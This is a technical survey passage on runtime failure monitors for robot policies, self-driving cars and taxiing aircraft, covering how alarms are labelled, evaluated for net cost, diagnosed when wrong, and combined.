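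Tube labels are least certain near the tube's boundary. Gupta and colleagues show two almost identical images, one from just inside the tube and one from just outside. The grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, so small errors in the calculation could change the labels of states like these. The calculation also stops at eight seconds, so a state from which the aircraft leaves the runway after nine seconds counts as safe.

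The method doesn't extend easily to more complicated machines. For a wheeled robot whose state has five numbers, Chakraborty and Bansal needed 6.5 days, even with a coarser grid. Adding a sixth number with 21 values would raise that to about 137 days. A robot arm that handles loose objects has far more numbers in its state. Every change of lighting or scenery also requires new images and a new tube.

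### Branching from a saved moment

Branching avoids the grid by examining only situations that the robot reached. The simulator saves the state of a run at regular intervals, then restores a saved state and continues the run from there in several ways. Because each branch starts from the same state, engineers can compare the outcome if the controller continues to the outcome if something else intervenes.

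*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with two policies that follow written instructions, OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA) and π0.5. The policies moved objects in LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, and in LIBERO-Plus, which alters the conditions of such tasks. They failed in 262 of 1,562 episodes, and the team ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved moments.

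In some branches, the policy simply continued. In the others, the robot first ran a fixed recovery routine in which it froze, lowered and released anything it was holding, drew back its arm and then returned control to the policy. The team added slight random noise to the arm's movements so that repeated branches could end differently. They called a moment recoverable if the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing within the time left. They estimated this chance cautiously, so two successes in four branches were not enough.

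| Policy and conditions | Failed episodes | With a moment recoverable by continuing | With a moment recoverable by the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by more noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, at least one of the two responses worked in 34 of the 66 failures. The routine more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in that row but reduced it for the weakened policy. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on both the robot's state and the response the alarm triggers.

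The 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing also complicate the definition of a correct alarm. At some point in each episode, the policy still had at least an even chance of succeeding on its own, although the recorded run failed. An alarm at that point looks right if engineers consider only the recorded run, but it could easily have been false. When the team removed the added noise, none of the continued branches they could check succeeded.

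In the first row, the last recoverable moment came at a median of step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the routine. Most alarms came too late for continuing to work. However, this alone doesn't show that the monitors were slow, because an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

The time limit matters here too. When the team gave each π0.5 branch a fresh time allowance instead of the time left in the episode, 29 of 55 failures changed label. The number of branches mattered less. For 20 failures, the team ran 32 branches per response from every saved moment (35,840 in total), and none of the 20 changed between recoverable and unrecoverable.

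### Accurate alarms that do net harm

A correct alarm is not always worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated what would happen if every alarm stopped the robot, reset the scene and started a new attempt. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. Every failure in their tests was a timeout, which would have required a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saved only the remaining time.

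One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had not moved far for a while. On LIBERO-Plus, it caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures and interrupted 7.25% of the successful attempts. At the policy's failure rate of 13.7%, that means roughly 121 failures caught, 16 failures missed and 63 successful attempts interrupted per 1,000 attempts.

| | Number | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | 0.09 resets saved | 11 saved |
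| Successful attempts interrupted | 63 | 1.24 resets lost | 78 lost |

The monitor would therefore waste the time and effort of about 67 resets. It could interrupt only about 1% of successful attempts and still break even. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could interrupt only about 3%.

The team compared 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five standard measures: three versions of AUROC and two measures of timing. The results favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the team did not show that acting on its alarms was better than never intervening for any of the 15 combinations. One reason the results looked favourable is that every failed episode lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps reached an AUROC of 1. When the team scored only the early part of each episode, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Matched-time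 evaluation guards against a similar error.

Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear saving. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of episodes, one monitor did save money, because there were more failures to stop and fewer successes to interrupt.

These results depend heavily on failures being harmless. By the same accounting, the gripper monitor would be worth using if each failure also caused damage equivalent to more than about 0.6 resets and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent that damage. For a car, where a missed failure can kill someone, missed failures would have to count for much more relative to false alarms.

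Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar problem with language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. A second model predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its warnings reduced one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. If a share $p$ of tasks would fail without intervention, and intervening rescues a share $r$ of those and spoils a share $d$ of the rest, the success rate changes by

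$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, which gives a gain of about 5 percentage points. With the same $r$ and $d$, intervention would do harm if fewer than 82% of tasks failed. The pilot needed no saved states and only 50 tasks, run with and without intervention. It can show whether a monitor helps overall, but not which alarms were right.

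### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these methods rely on the simulator to record correctly whether the robot failed. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, tested this for three sets of simulated robot tasks. They found 61 faults in the rules that determine success. Of these, 40 counted incomplete tasks as successes and 21 counted completed tasks as failures. In one task, robots got credit for ringing a bell when the gripper had stopped above it. In another, the rule rejected a stapler that was on its mat but turned by 5 degrees. Repairing the rules changed up to 9.1% of a policy's results.

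Such faults can make a perfect monitor look poor. Suppose 10 of 100 runs really fail, and the monitor flags exactly those 10. If the rule labels three of the failures as successes and five of the successes as failures, the monitor appears to catch only 7 of 12 failures and to raise three false alarms.

Models that assess the video are not yet accurate enough to replace the rules. *FailBench* (2026) tests such models on real and simulated robot attempts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

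Even when the rule is correct, the simulator's physics can be wrong. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that released a can in a basket. The simulator wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall and threw it out at 22 metres a second. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures involved an error of this kind. If a monitor raised no alarm before such a failure, that arguably should not count as a missed detection.

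Branching also requires the simulator to restore a saved state exactly. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX, a widely used physics engine, can't do this once objects touch. The restored run drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres, enough to change whether a grasp succeeds. The researchers therefore replay each run from the beginning. Chen and colleagues found kitchen tasks in which a successful state could count as a failure after it was restored, because the success rule used target positions from another scene.

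Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a different engine, MuJoCo, and checked 3,000 restored moments, all of which reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. A stricter test still found that some branches had received the wrong camera noise, so the team reran them. Exact restoration shows that a branch continues the same simulated run, but not that a real robot would behave the same way.

### What physical trials can show

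Engineers cannot return a real car to the moment before an alarm. If failures do little harm, they can record alarms without acting on them, as Ayerdi and colleagues did when they let their rover leave its taped road. They learn how each run ended, but not whether a fallback would have helped.

Engineers could also choose at random which alarms to ignore. Suppose they ignore 60 alarms and the controller fails after 12 of them. Then about 20% of all alarms are probably right, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 32%. An operator who instead ignored only the alarms that looked harmless would make the monitor seem worse than it is.

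Ignoring alarms on public roads is too dangerous. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if a human operator had not taken over from a self-driving car. The car's own software continued the drive in simulation from the recorded position, speed and sensor data. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, a model of human reactions estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

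The cars covered 6.1 million miles with an operator and 65,000 without one. They had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 29 that the operators had probably prevented. Five of the eight most serious contacts were simulated, so the actual contacts alone would have made the software look safer than it was.

According to the simulations, more than 99.9% of the takeovers weren't needed to prevent contact. Operators took over for safety reasons in only a tiny fraction of cases, so this figure doesn't show that they were almost always wrong to worry. The simulations are also uncertain, because they cover only a few seconds and give each road user a single reaction, although real drivers differ in how fast they respond. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*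 (2020) describes closed-course tests that check whether the simulated car brakes like the real one, but such tests can't confirm how another driver would have reacted.

Where no simulation is available, expert judgement may be the only evidence. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients after cardiac arrest, whose treatment can hide whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions against the actual outcome where that is known, and against doctors' estimates where it is not. Engineers could evaluate recorded alarms the same way, provided they report results based on known outcomes separately from those based on expert estimates.

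## How can the cause of a wrong verdict be found?

Engineers can look for the cause of a false alarm or a missed detection by replaying the recording and changing one part of the system at a time. The right repair depends on the cause, so retraining the autoencoder won't fix a delay caused by smoothing, nor will raising the threshold help an autoencoder detect a small obstacle.

### Four checks on a wrong verdict

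The following sequence is original to this report and is based on the causes covered so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies when the engineers already know the verdict was wrong, for example because they let the controller carry on in a simulator.

1. Was the input familiar? Answer this without the monitor's score. Look up the road, weather and time of day in the training log, and have a person examine the most similar training images.
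2. Did the score misjudge its familiarity? Find where the score ranks among the scores of held-out normal inputs. The score is at fault if an unfamiliar input ranks near the middle or a familiar one ranks near the top.
3. Did the threshold or the smoothing decide the verdict? Run the recorded scores through the alarm rule again without smoothing. Then recalibrate the threshold on random halves of the normal data and see whether the verdict changes.
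4. Did the controller respond unexpectedly? After a false alarm, paint the unfamiliar part out of the image and see whether the controller's command changes. After a miss, compare its commands with those of human drivers in similar scenes.

A verdict can have more than one cause, so it is worth making all four checks.

### A false alarm and a miss

The two cases below are invented, but they use the typical reconstruction error (0.038) and the threshold (0.056) from SelfOracle's fit for the DAVE-2 steering network.

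The false alarm comes in the street hung with festival banners, where the car holds its lane.

1. The training log has no street with banners, and the most similar images show bare streets. The input was unfamiliar.
2. The score is 0.070, which fewer than 1% of normal frames exceed. The score judged the scene correctly.
3. The score stays at that level for six seconds, so the alarm also comes without smoothing. Recalibration moves the threshold only between 0.054 and 0.058.
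4. With the banners painted out, the steering command changes by less than a tenth of a degree. The network apparently ignores them.

The alarm was false because the controller coped with an unfamiliar scene. A more accurate measure of familiarity would have raised it too.

In the second case, a crate falls off a truck 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres a second. The car needs 8 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten frames a second, and the monitor averages the score over the last ten frames. The image is 66 by 200 pixels, and the autoencoder reconstructs plain road in place of the crate, with an error of 0.5 at each pixel.

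| Distance to the crate | Size of the crate in pixels | Score of this frame | Average over ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 20 × 20 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| 10 m | 30 × 30 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| 9 m | 33 × 33 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 7 m | 43 × 43 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| 6 m | 50 × 50 | 0.085 | 0.058 |

The alarm comes at 6 metres, too late to stop, so it counts as a miss.

1. No training image shows an object lying in the lane. The input was unfamiliar.
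2. About one in five normal frames scores higher than the first frame with the crate. The score misjudged the scene.
3. Without smoothing, the alarm would have come at 9 metres, just in time.
4. The network steered straight ahead, as it would on an empty road. It had never seen an obstacle, so its failure is no surprise.

Both the score and the smoothing contributed. Removing the smoothing would have prevented this crash with a metre to spare, and a score more sensitive to small objects could have triggered the alarm up to 6 metres earlier.

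The diagnosis would be different for the ordinary bend in low sun, where the car runs wide. The scene was familiar, so its low score was correct. Only the fourth check would reveal the fault, which is that the network steers more weakly than human drivers did in similar bends.

Most published diagnostic methods explain what changed in the input or what went wrong in the controller. They help with the first and fourth checks, but few test why the monitor itself was wrong.

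### Which part of the image raised the score?

Reconstruction error is an average over pixels, so the simplest way to explain a score is to display each pixel's squared error as an *error map*. In the first frame with the crate, the crate covers 3% of the pixels and contributes 17% of the total error. A person might notice the crate on the map even though the average hides it.

Wang and colleagues tested how well such maps locate the cause of a navigation failure. They divided each image into left, middle and right thirds and marked the thirds that contained the cause, such as a person stepping in front of the robot. They added up the map's values in each third. Error maps from a variational autoencoder were noisy and highlighted fine texture all over the image.

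*Grad-CAM* estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a network's output by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the network's internal features. Wang and colleagues applied it to the divergence score computed from the codes. The resulting maps located causes more accurately than pixel errors did, even with the same autoencoder. The maps from their retrained controller were more accurate still.

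The maps also helped explain some false alarms. In one scene, the retrained controller's map showed that chairs and tables had set off the alarm too early.

To test whether the maps were useful, the team let the robot turn away from the highlighted region. It recovered from 17 of the 18 sudden obstacles it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose recovery moves at random. For obstructions it could get around with a short manoeuvre, it recovered in 75% of trials with the map and 55% without. Some of the remaining failures occurred because a spurious highlight sent the robot back towards the obstruction.

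An error map shows which region produced the score, but not whether the controller depends on that region. The banners would be bright on the map, but only the fourth check shows that the steering network does not depend on them.

### Rain, brightness or something else

A map can show that the whole image is unusual without showing why. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, tried to name the property that changed. They used a *β-VAE*, a variational autoencoder whose training puts extra weight, β, on keeping the codes close to a standard bell curve. With a suitable weight, the code tends to be *disentangled*, meaning that each number in it represents a separate property of the scene, such as rain.

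A longer paper, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2021), sets out the method:

1. Group the training scenes so that mainly one property varies within each group.
2. Find the code numbers whose divergence from the bell curve varies most within each group.
3. Use the most sensitive number as the indicator for that property, and a larger set of sensitive numbers as a general detector.
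4. During driving, turn the divergences into alarms with p-values and a martingale, much as Cai and Koutsoukos did.

The test used a simulated car steered by DAVE-2. The training scenes had rain and brightness settings between 0% and 50%. Each row of the table is one test scene.

| Test scene | General detector | Rain indicator | Brightness indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
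| Heavier rain | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Brighter | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Heavier rain and brighter | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New road | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Every result is correct, and the last row shows that the method can report a change without attributing it to the wrong property. However, five scenes of 20 seconds each are too few to estimate how often it identifies the right cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues reported 97.2% precision and 86.3% recall for detecting unfamiliar scenes, not for identifying the cause. They mention traffic density as another possible cause, but tested only rain and lighting.

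The code was also far from fully disentangled. For each property, the 2021 paper measures how much more information the best code number carries about it than the second best. The result was 0.0018, where 1 is perfect separation. The number chosen to indicate brightness was also the second most sensitive to rain. When one number responds to two properties that tend to change together, the method identifies both as causes.

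Grouping the scenes requires labels for rain, brightness and any other condition the designer wants to name. A simulator provides these labels, but real driving data often lacks them, and a person then has to choose the groups' boundaries.

### Several monitors on one stream of data

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several monitors at once and identify the type of change by which monitor raises an alarm first. Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. A deteriorating camera changes the images, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path, so they put one monitor on the images and another on the estimates of the aircraft's position and heading.

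In each monitor, a small network tries to tell which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can only guess. After $n$ attempts with $S_n$ correct answers, the monitor computes

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\big((1+e)/2\big)^n}.$$

Each correct answer multiplies $M$ by about 1.46, and each wrong answer multiplies it by about 0.54. If the network is only guessing, these factors average 1, so $M$ is a martingale. The monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 100, which takes at least 13 attempts. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit applies to each monitor separately, so with three monitors the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 3%.

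The team added a third monitor, for brightness, which used the internal features that responded most to brightness in an image classifier. The table gives the average number of samples before each monitor raised an alarm, and how often the right monitor raised its alarm first.

| What changed | Image monitor | Position monitor | Brightness monitor | Right monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alarm | 100% |
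| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alarm | 100% |
| Brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

Repairs reduced the error much more when they matched its cause. Camera noise raised the mean squared error of the position and heading estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.175, but retraining on recent images reduced it only to 0.428. At the new airport, retraining reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while replacing the camera reduced it only to 0.759.

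The method can identify only changes the designer foresaw. Without the brightness monitor, the image monitor would usually have raised the first alarm after a change in brightness, and the engineers might have replaced a working camera. The method also needs many samples, so it suits gradual changes over repeated runs. Hindy and colleagues note that a single dangerous event calls for an immediate fallback instead.

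*WATCH* (Prinster et al., 2025) describes a monitor that uses weighted martingales and adapts to mild changes in the input. It classifies harmful changes either as inputs too far from the training data to adapt to, or as a change in the correct output for a given input. The second type can make a controller fail on familiar images.

### Naming the fault on a humanoid robot

Robots without cameras also need diagnoses, and there the equivalent of an error map is a separate score for each sensor reading. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built such a monitor for a humanoid robot. A recurrent autoencoder learns normal movement in simulation and rebuilds each reading as a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The score of a reading $o_i$ is, apart from a constant,

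$$\ell_i = \frac{(o_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i.$$

A deviation of 0.1 adds 2 to the score of a steady reading with $\sigma_i = 0.05$, but only 0.125 to the score of a variable reading with $\sigma_i = 0.2$. The monitor raises an alarm if any single score exceeds its own limit or if the average exceeds a general limit. Separate limits matter because a large change in one score barely moves the average, which is also why small obstacles are hard to detect. With 100 readings, a rise of 20 in one score raises the average by only 0.2. In the team's tests, using the highest score instead of the average improved detection by 14.3%.

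In simulation, RAPT detected 72% of disturbed episodes while raising false alarms in 0.5% of normal ones. The next best method, a recurrent variational autoencoder, detected 38% at the same false alarm rate. Both figures include detections by a simple check that each reading stays within its normal range.

The team ran 78 trials on the real robot. RAPT with the range check detected 56 of the 63 disturbed runs (89%) and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. If the false alarm rate were still 0.5%, the chance of any false alarm in 15 runs would be only 7%, so the rate on the real robot is probably higher. The disturbed runs included pushes, extra loads and motor failures. Some of the 56 detections might count as false alarms if the standard were whether the robot would have fallen.

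To diagnose an alarm, RAPT estimates how much each recent reading contributed to the score. It changes the readings gradually from baseline values to the real ones and adds up each reading's effect as it does so. A language model then chooses a cause from 21 categories, using a summary of these contributions, the joint movements, the task and, if available, one camera image.

The team tested this on 16 recordings of faults that developed over time, leaving out faults that were obvious from the start. With the camera image, the model's first choice was right in 12 cases (75%), and the right category was among its top three in all 16. Without the image, these counts fell to 10 and 14. With so few recordings, the true accuracy of the first choice with the image could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%.

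All 16 recordings came from correct detections, so they don't show how the method would explain a false alarm or a miss. The method could still help with the first check. While setting up the robot, the team found that some alarms came from a configuration error in the wrist motors. Engineers who had assumed these alarms were false would have overlooked a real fault.

### Explaining a failure from inside the controller

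Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for the explanation in the controller's internal activity. They use a *sparse autoencoder* to separate the concepts that the controller represents. It has many more features than its input has numbers, but only a few are active at a time. Because the autoencoder is meant to separate concepts, they don't use its reconstruction error as the alarm score.

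A feature gets a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The name must also hold in new episodes. The monitor records how long and how often each named feature has been active, and its alarm score $s$ is a weighted sum of these records $z_j$. The difference from the average score $\bar{s}$ in successful episodes therefore splits exactly into one part per record:

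$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j).$$

If the record for "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and rises from its usual 0.1 to 0.6, it adds 1 to the score. If the record for "bowl grasped" has a weight of −1.5 and falls from its usual 0.5 to 0, it adds 0.75. Together they suggest that the controller was about to close the gripper but never detected a grasp. A language model summarizes the largest contributions in a short note.

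On four simulated tasks with the π0.5 policy, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A monitor that used all the internal activity instead of named features had an AUROC of 0.988 and a false alarm rate of 6%. Using named features therefore did not reduce accuracy on these tasks.

The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. The note gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about a third of the simulated π0.5 failures and 3 of 8 failures on a real robot. In simulation, a simple rule that used the same records did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover every phase of a task.

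Even a reliable name may not describe what a feature does. The team tested this by forcing features to stay active while the controller ran. In OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, one feature correctly predicted movement in the direction it was named for, but forcing it to stay active reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

The paper also explains some of the monitor's misses. In a cup-stacking task on the real robot, the best version of the monitor caught every failure with the second cup. It caught none with the first because the operator had stopped those attempts before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. On a simulated pot-lifting task, most failures happened after the part of the recording that the monitor scored.

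### Sorting a monitor's mistakes by cause

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, provide a good model for analysing mistakes case by case. They studied policies that generate actions by *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and moves it towards an action in several steps. When the policy is certain, the path is straight and its speed is constant. When several actions are plausible or the input is unfamiliar, the path tends to bend. The score adds up the sizes of the changes in velocity over the first $p$ steps and divides the total by the average speed $\bar{u}$ in those steps:

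$$\frac{1}{\bar{u}} \sum_{k=2}^{p} \lVert u_k - u_{k-1} \rVert,$$

where $u_k$ is the velocity at step $k$.

Three equal velocities give a score of 0. If the third turns by a right angle at the same speed, the score is about 1.41.

With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught between 40% and 87% of failures in eight simulated settings and 94% on a real two-armed robot. The team then examined episodes where it was wrong:

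| Mistake | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The robot turns on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one | The policy misunderstood the instruction but was confident in its action |
| Miss | The robot fails at a precise task, such as pressing a small button or fitting a blender lid | The errors are too small to stand out from the score's normal variation |
| False alarm | The robot needs several attempts to grasp a fallen object | The policy struggled, then corrected itself |
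| False alarm | The robot pauses to find an object that is out of sight | The policy stalled, then continued |

The wrong verdict in the burner case comes from a limit of the score, which measures uncertainty only in the part of the network that generates movements. The misunderstanding arose in the part that interprets the instruction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* recommends separate detectors for erratic behaviour and for steady actions that don't advance the task. A detector for erratic behaviour may miss these steady failures even when it works as intended.

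Rao and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to the simulator's success rule, which is based only on the final state and leaves out temporary trouble. These alarms responded to real trouble, but they were still false because the robot recovered without help.

The success rule was clearly wrong in a few other episodes, where the robot completed the task but the simulator recorded a failure. Engineers should therefore check the recorded outcome before looking for a fault in the monitor.

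The team did not count how many mistakes each cause produced, so the analysis doesn't show which repair would help most. It also relies on the researchers' interpretation of each episode. They did not, for example, correct the policy's understanding of the instruction and run the burner task again.

The same paper includes a test of the other kind of diagnosis, which locates a change in the input. When an operator covered the left wrist camera, the average score for the left arm's movements rose from 0.057 to 0.095, while the right arm's barely changed. The left arm's alarm came 1.2 seconds after the camera was covered and the right arm's after 16.5 seconds. These results correctly identify the affected arm, but they explain a correct detection rather than a wrong verdict.

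### How much work explains the monitor's own mistakes?

Little published work examines why a monitor gave a wrong verdict, and most of it consists of short discussions of selected examples. There seems to be no general method for finding the cause.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives examples of wrong verdicts from a monitor that checks predictions of how other road users will move. The monitor missed wrong predictions when the predictor had allowed for a wide range of movements. It raised false alarms in ordinary scenes when another road user was very close and the predicted range was narrow. In both cases, the predictor's stated uncertainty influenced the verdict. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* suggests that some of SelfOracle's alarms came when unusual images prompted the car to correct itself, but doesn't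 test this explanation.

Counting wrong verdicts by cause is more informative. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a monitor for unfamiliar objects in photographs. An object detector proposes objects and their classes, and a second model tries to confirm them. At the chosen threshold, the monitor wrongly rejected 5.00% of detections from the familiar data. Errors by the object detector, such as a wrong class or an object that wasn't there, accounted for 4.73 percentage points, and the second model's failure to confirm real objects accounted for the other 0.27. Nearly 95% of the apparent false alarms therefore originated in the object detector, before the second model's check, and many of them exposed real detector errors.

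The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the verdict changes. *FailBench* did this with models that judge from a video whether a robot succeeded. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. The deciding detail often filled only a few dozen pixels, so the researchers cropped the videos to the relevant region, without telling the cropping model how the attempt had ended.

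Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It raised the best model's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. On assembly tasks that depend heavily on contact, balanced accuracy rose from 0.567 to 0.591. The small size of the deciding detail therefore caused some errors, but it was not the main cause in those tasks.

Engineers could test the crate case in the same way. If they crop the first frame to a 66-by-66-pixel square around the lane, the crate adds 0.023 to the reconstruction error instead of 0.008. If the rest of the crop has the same typical error as before, the score rises from 0.046 to 0.061. If few normal frames score that high when cropped the same way, averaging over the whole image caused the low score.

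## What reduces both kinds of error, and at what cost?

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to give the monitor better information or make the controller less dependent on a perfect monitor. They can train the monitor on failures, combine monitors that respond to different problems, or keep a safe fallback reachable at all times. Training on failures gives the monitor information about which inputs are dangerous, whereas a distance in latent space only measures how familiar an input is.

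### Training the monitor on failures

The taxiing detector of Gupta and colleagues is an ordinary image classifier that estimates the probability of failure from a single image. They trained it in about an hour on one graphics card, using images labelled with backward reachable tubes.

The team tested it at 5 p.m., a time of day not included in the training images, on the three training runways and two new ones. Across runways and cloud conditions, it caught 90% to 97% of the failure images and classified 90% to 98% of all images correctly.

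The detector had learned more than which scenes are unusual. It flagged daytime images in which the controller would mistake a runway marking for the centreline. It also flagged one view by day but correctly accepted the same view at night, when the runway lights helped the controller find its position. Familiarity alone would not explain this difference, because the training data covered both day and night.

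It is unclear how much better the detector is than rules based on perception error or ensemble disagreement, because the paper compares them only on maps of the states and gives no recall figures for those rules.

As a fallback, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 metres a second each time the detector flagged an image. In one test case, this reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%, preventing about three in ten failures. That is a small gain for a detector that catches over 90% of failure images, and weak braking is a likely reason. At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 metres a second needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every image is flagged. If it is already near the edge and pointing outwards, it will leave the runway before it stops.

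Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, improved the detector and reduced the share to 14.83% with the same braking rule. They approximated the tubes with a neural network, which let them cover three times of day and two cloud conditions in a single calculation that took about 15 hours.

### The trade-off returns on new runways

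The 2024 version also sets its threshold from failure images, with a target of missing at most 0.5% of them. The resulting threshold is very cautious and flags any image with an estimated failure probability of at least 1.9%. The table gives averages over the five runways.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated on the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
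| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

If a quarter of the test images showed failures, the first calibration would catch three more failures and add 48 false alarms for every 1,000 images.

False alarms were most common on one of the new runways. With the first calibration, the detector caught 99.9% of failures there but classified only 70% to 72% of images correctly. Nearly all the mistakes must have been false alarms, so about 28% to 30% of all images triggered one.

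The detector was poor at predicting one type of failure that was absent from its training data. Yellow lines on a test runway misled the controller, and none of the training runways had such lines. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the lines simply because they were new, which is one argument for using both kinds of monitor.

### Failure data for robot policies

Few robots have a simulator and equations of motion good enough to compute a tube. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outcome of each recorded run to label its steps for risk. Every step of a successful run is labeled 0. In a failed run, the label rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, so nobody has to decide when the failure began.

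ReAP computes two scores and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. For the first, a detector estimates the risk from the current camera images. For the second, a predictor estimates how the detector's internal code will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions, and the detector scores this predicted code.

The table shows results for OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, averaged over target false alarm rates from 5% to 25%. The first two columns are calculated from the team's reported accuracy and timing measures. In the last column, a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run.

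| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average position of first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, current images only | 70% | 21% | 45% of the way through |
| ReAP, predicted outcome only | 76% | 23% | 41% |
| ReAP, either score | 81% | 27% | 33% |
| Römer and colleagues' monitor, built from successful runs | 69% | 7% | 81% |

Using failure data gave much earlier warnings here, but more false alarms. The earlier warnings may be worth the extra false alarms, because in one setting of the *RESCUE* experiments, half of the recoverable failures became unrecoverable before a third of the run was over. On a second policy, π0, ReAP flagged only about 5% of successful runs and caught about 78% of failures.

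### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

When either of two scores can raise the alarm, as in ReAP, the monitor combines their false alarms as well as their detections. If several monitors flag failures independently, with true positive rates $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots$$

and the false positive rates combine in the same way. Two monitors that each catch 60% of failures and flag 10% of safe cases would together catch 84% and flag 19%.

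Dario and colleagues measured this effect on their runway-finding network. They combined their simple OOD monitor with two others:

- An *operating-conditions* monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which the designers intended the network.
- A *model-scope* monitor records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and flags values outside it.

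The table shows the errors the monitors rejected (safety gain), the errors they let through (residual hazard) and the correct outputs they rejected (availability cost), all as shares of the ordinary test images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
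| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

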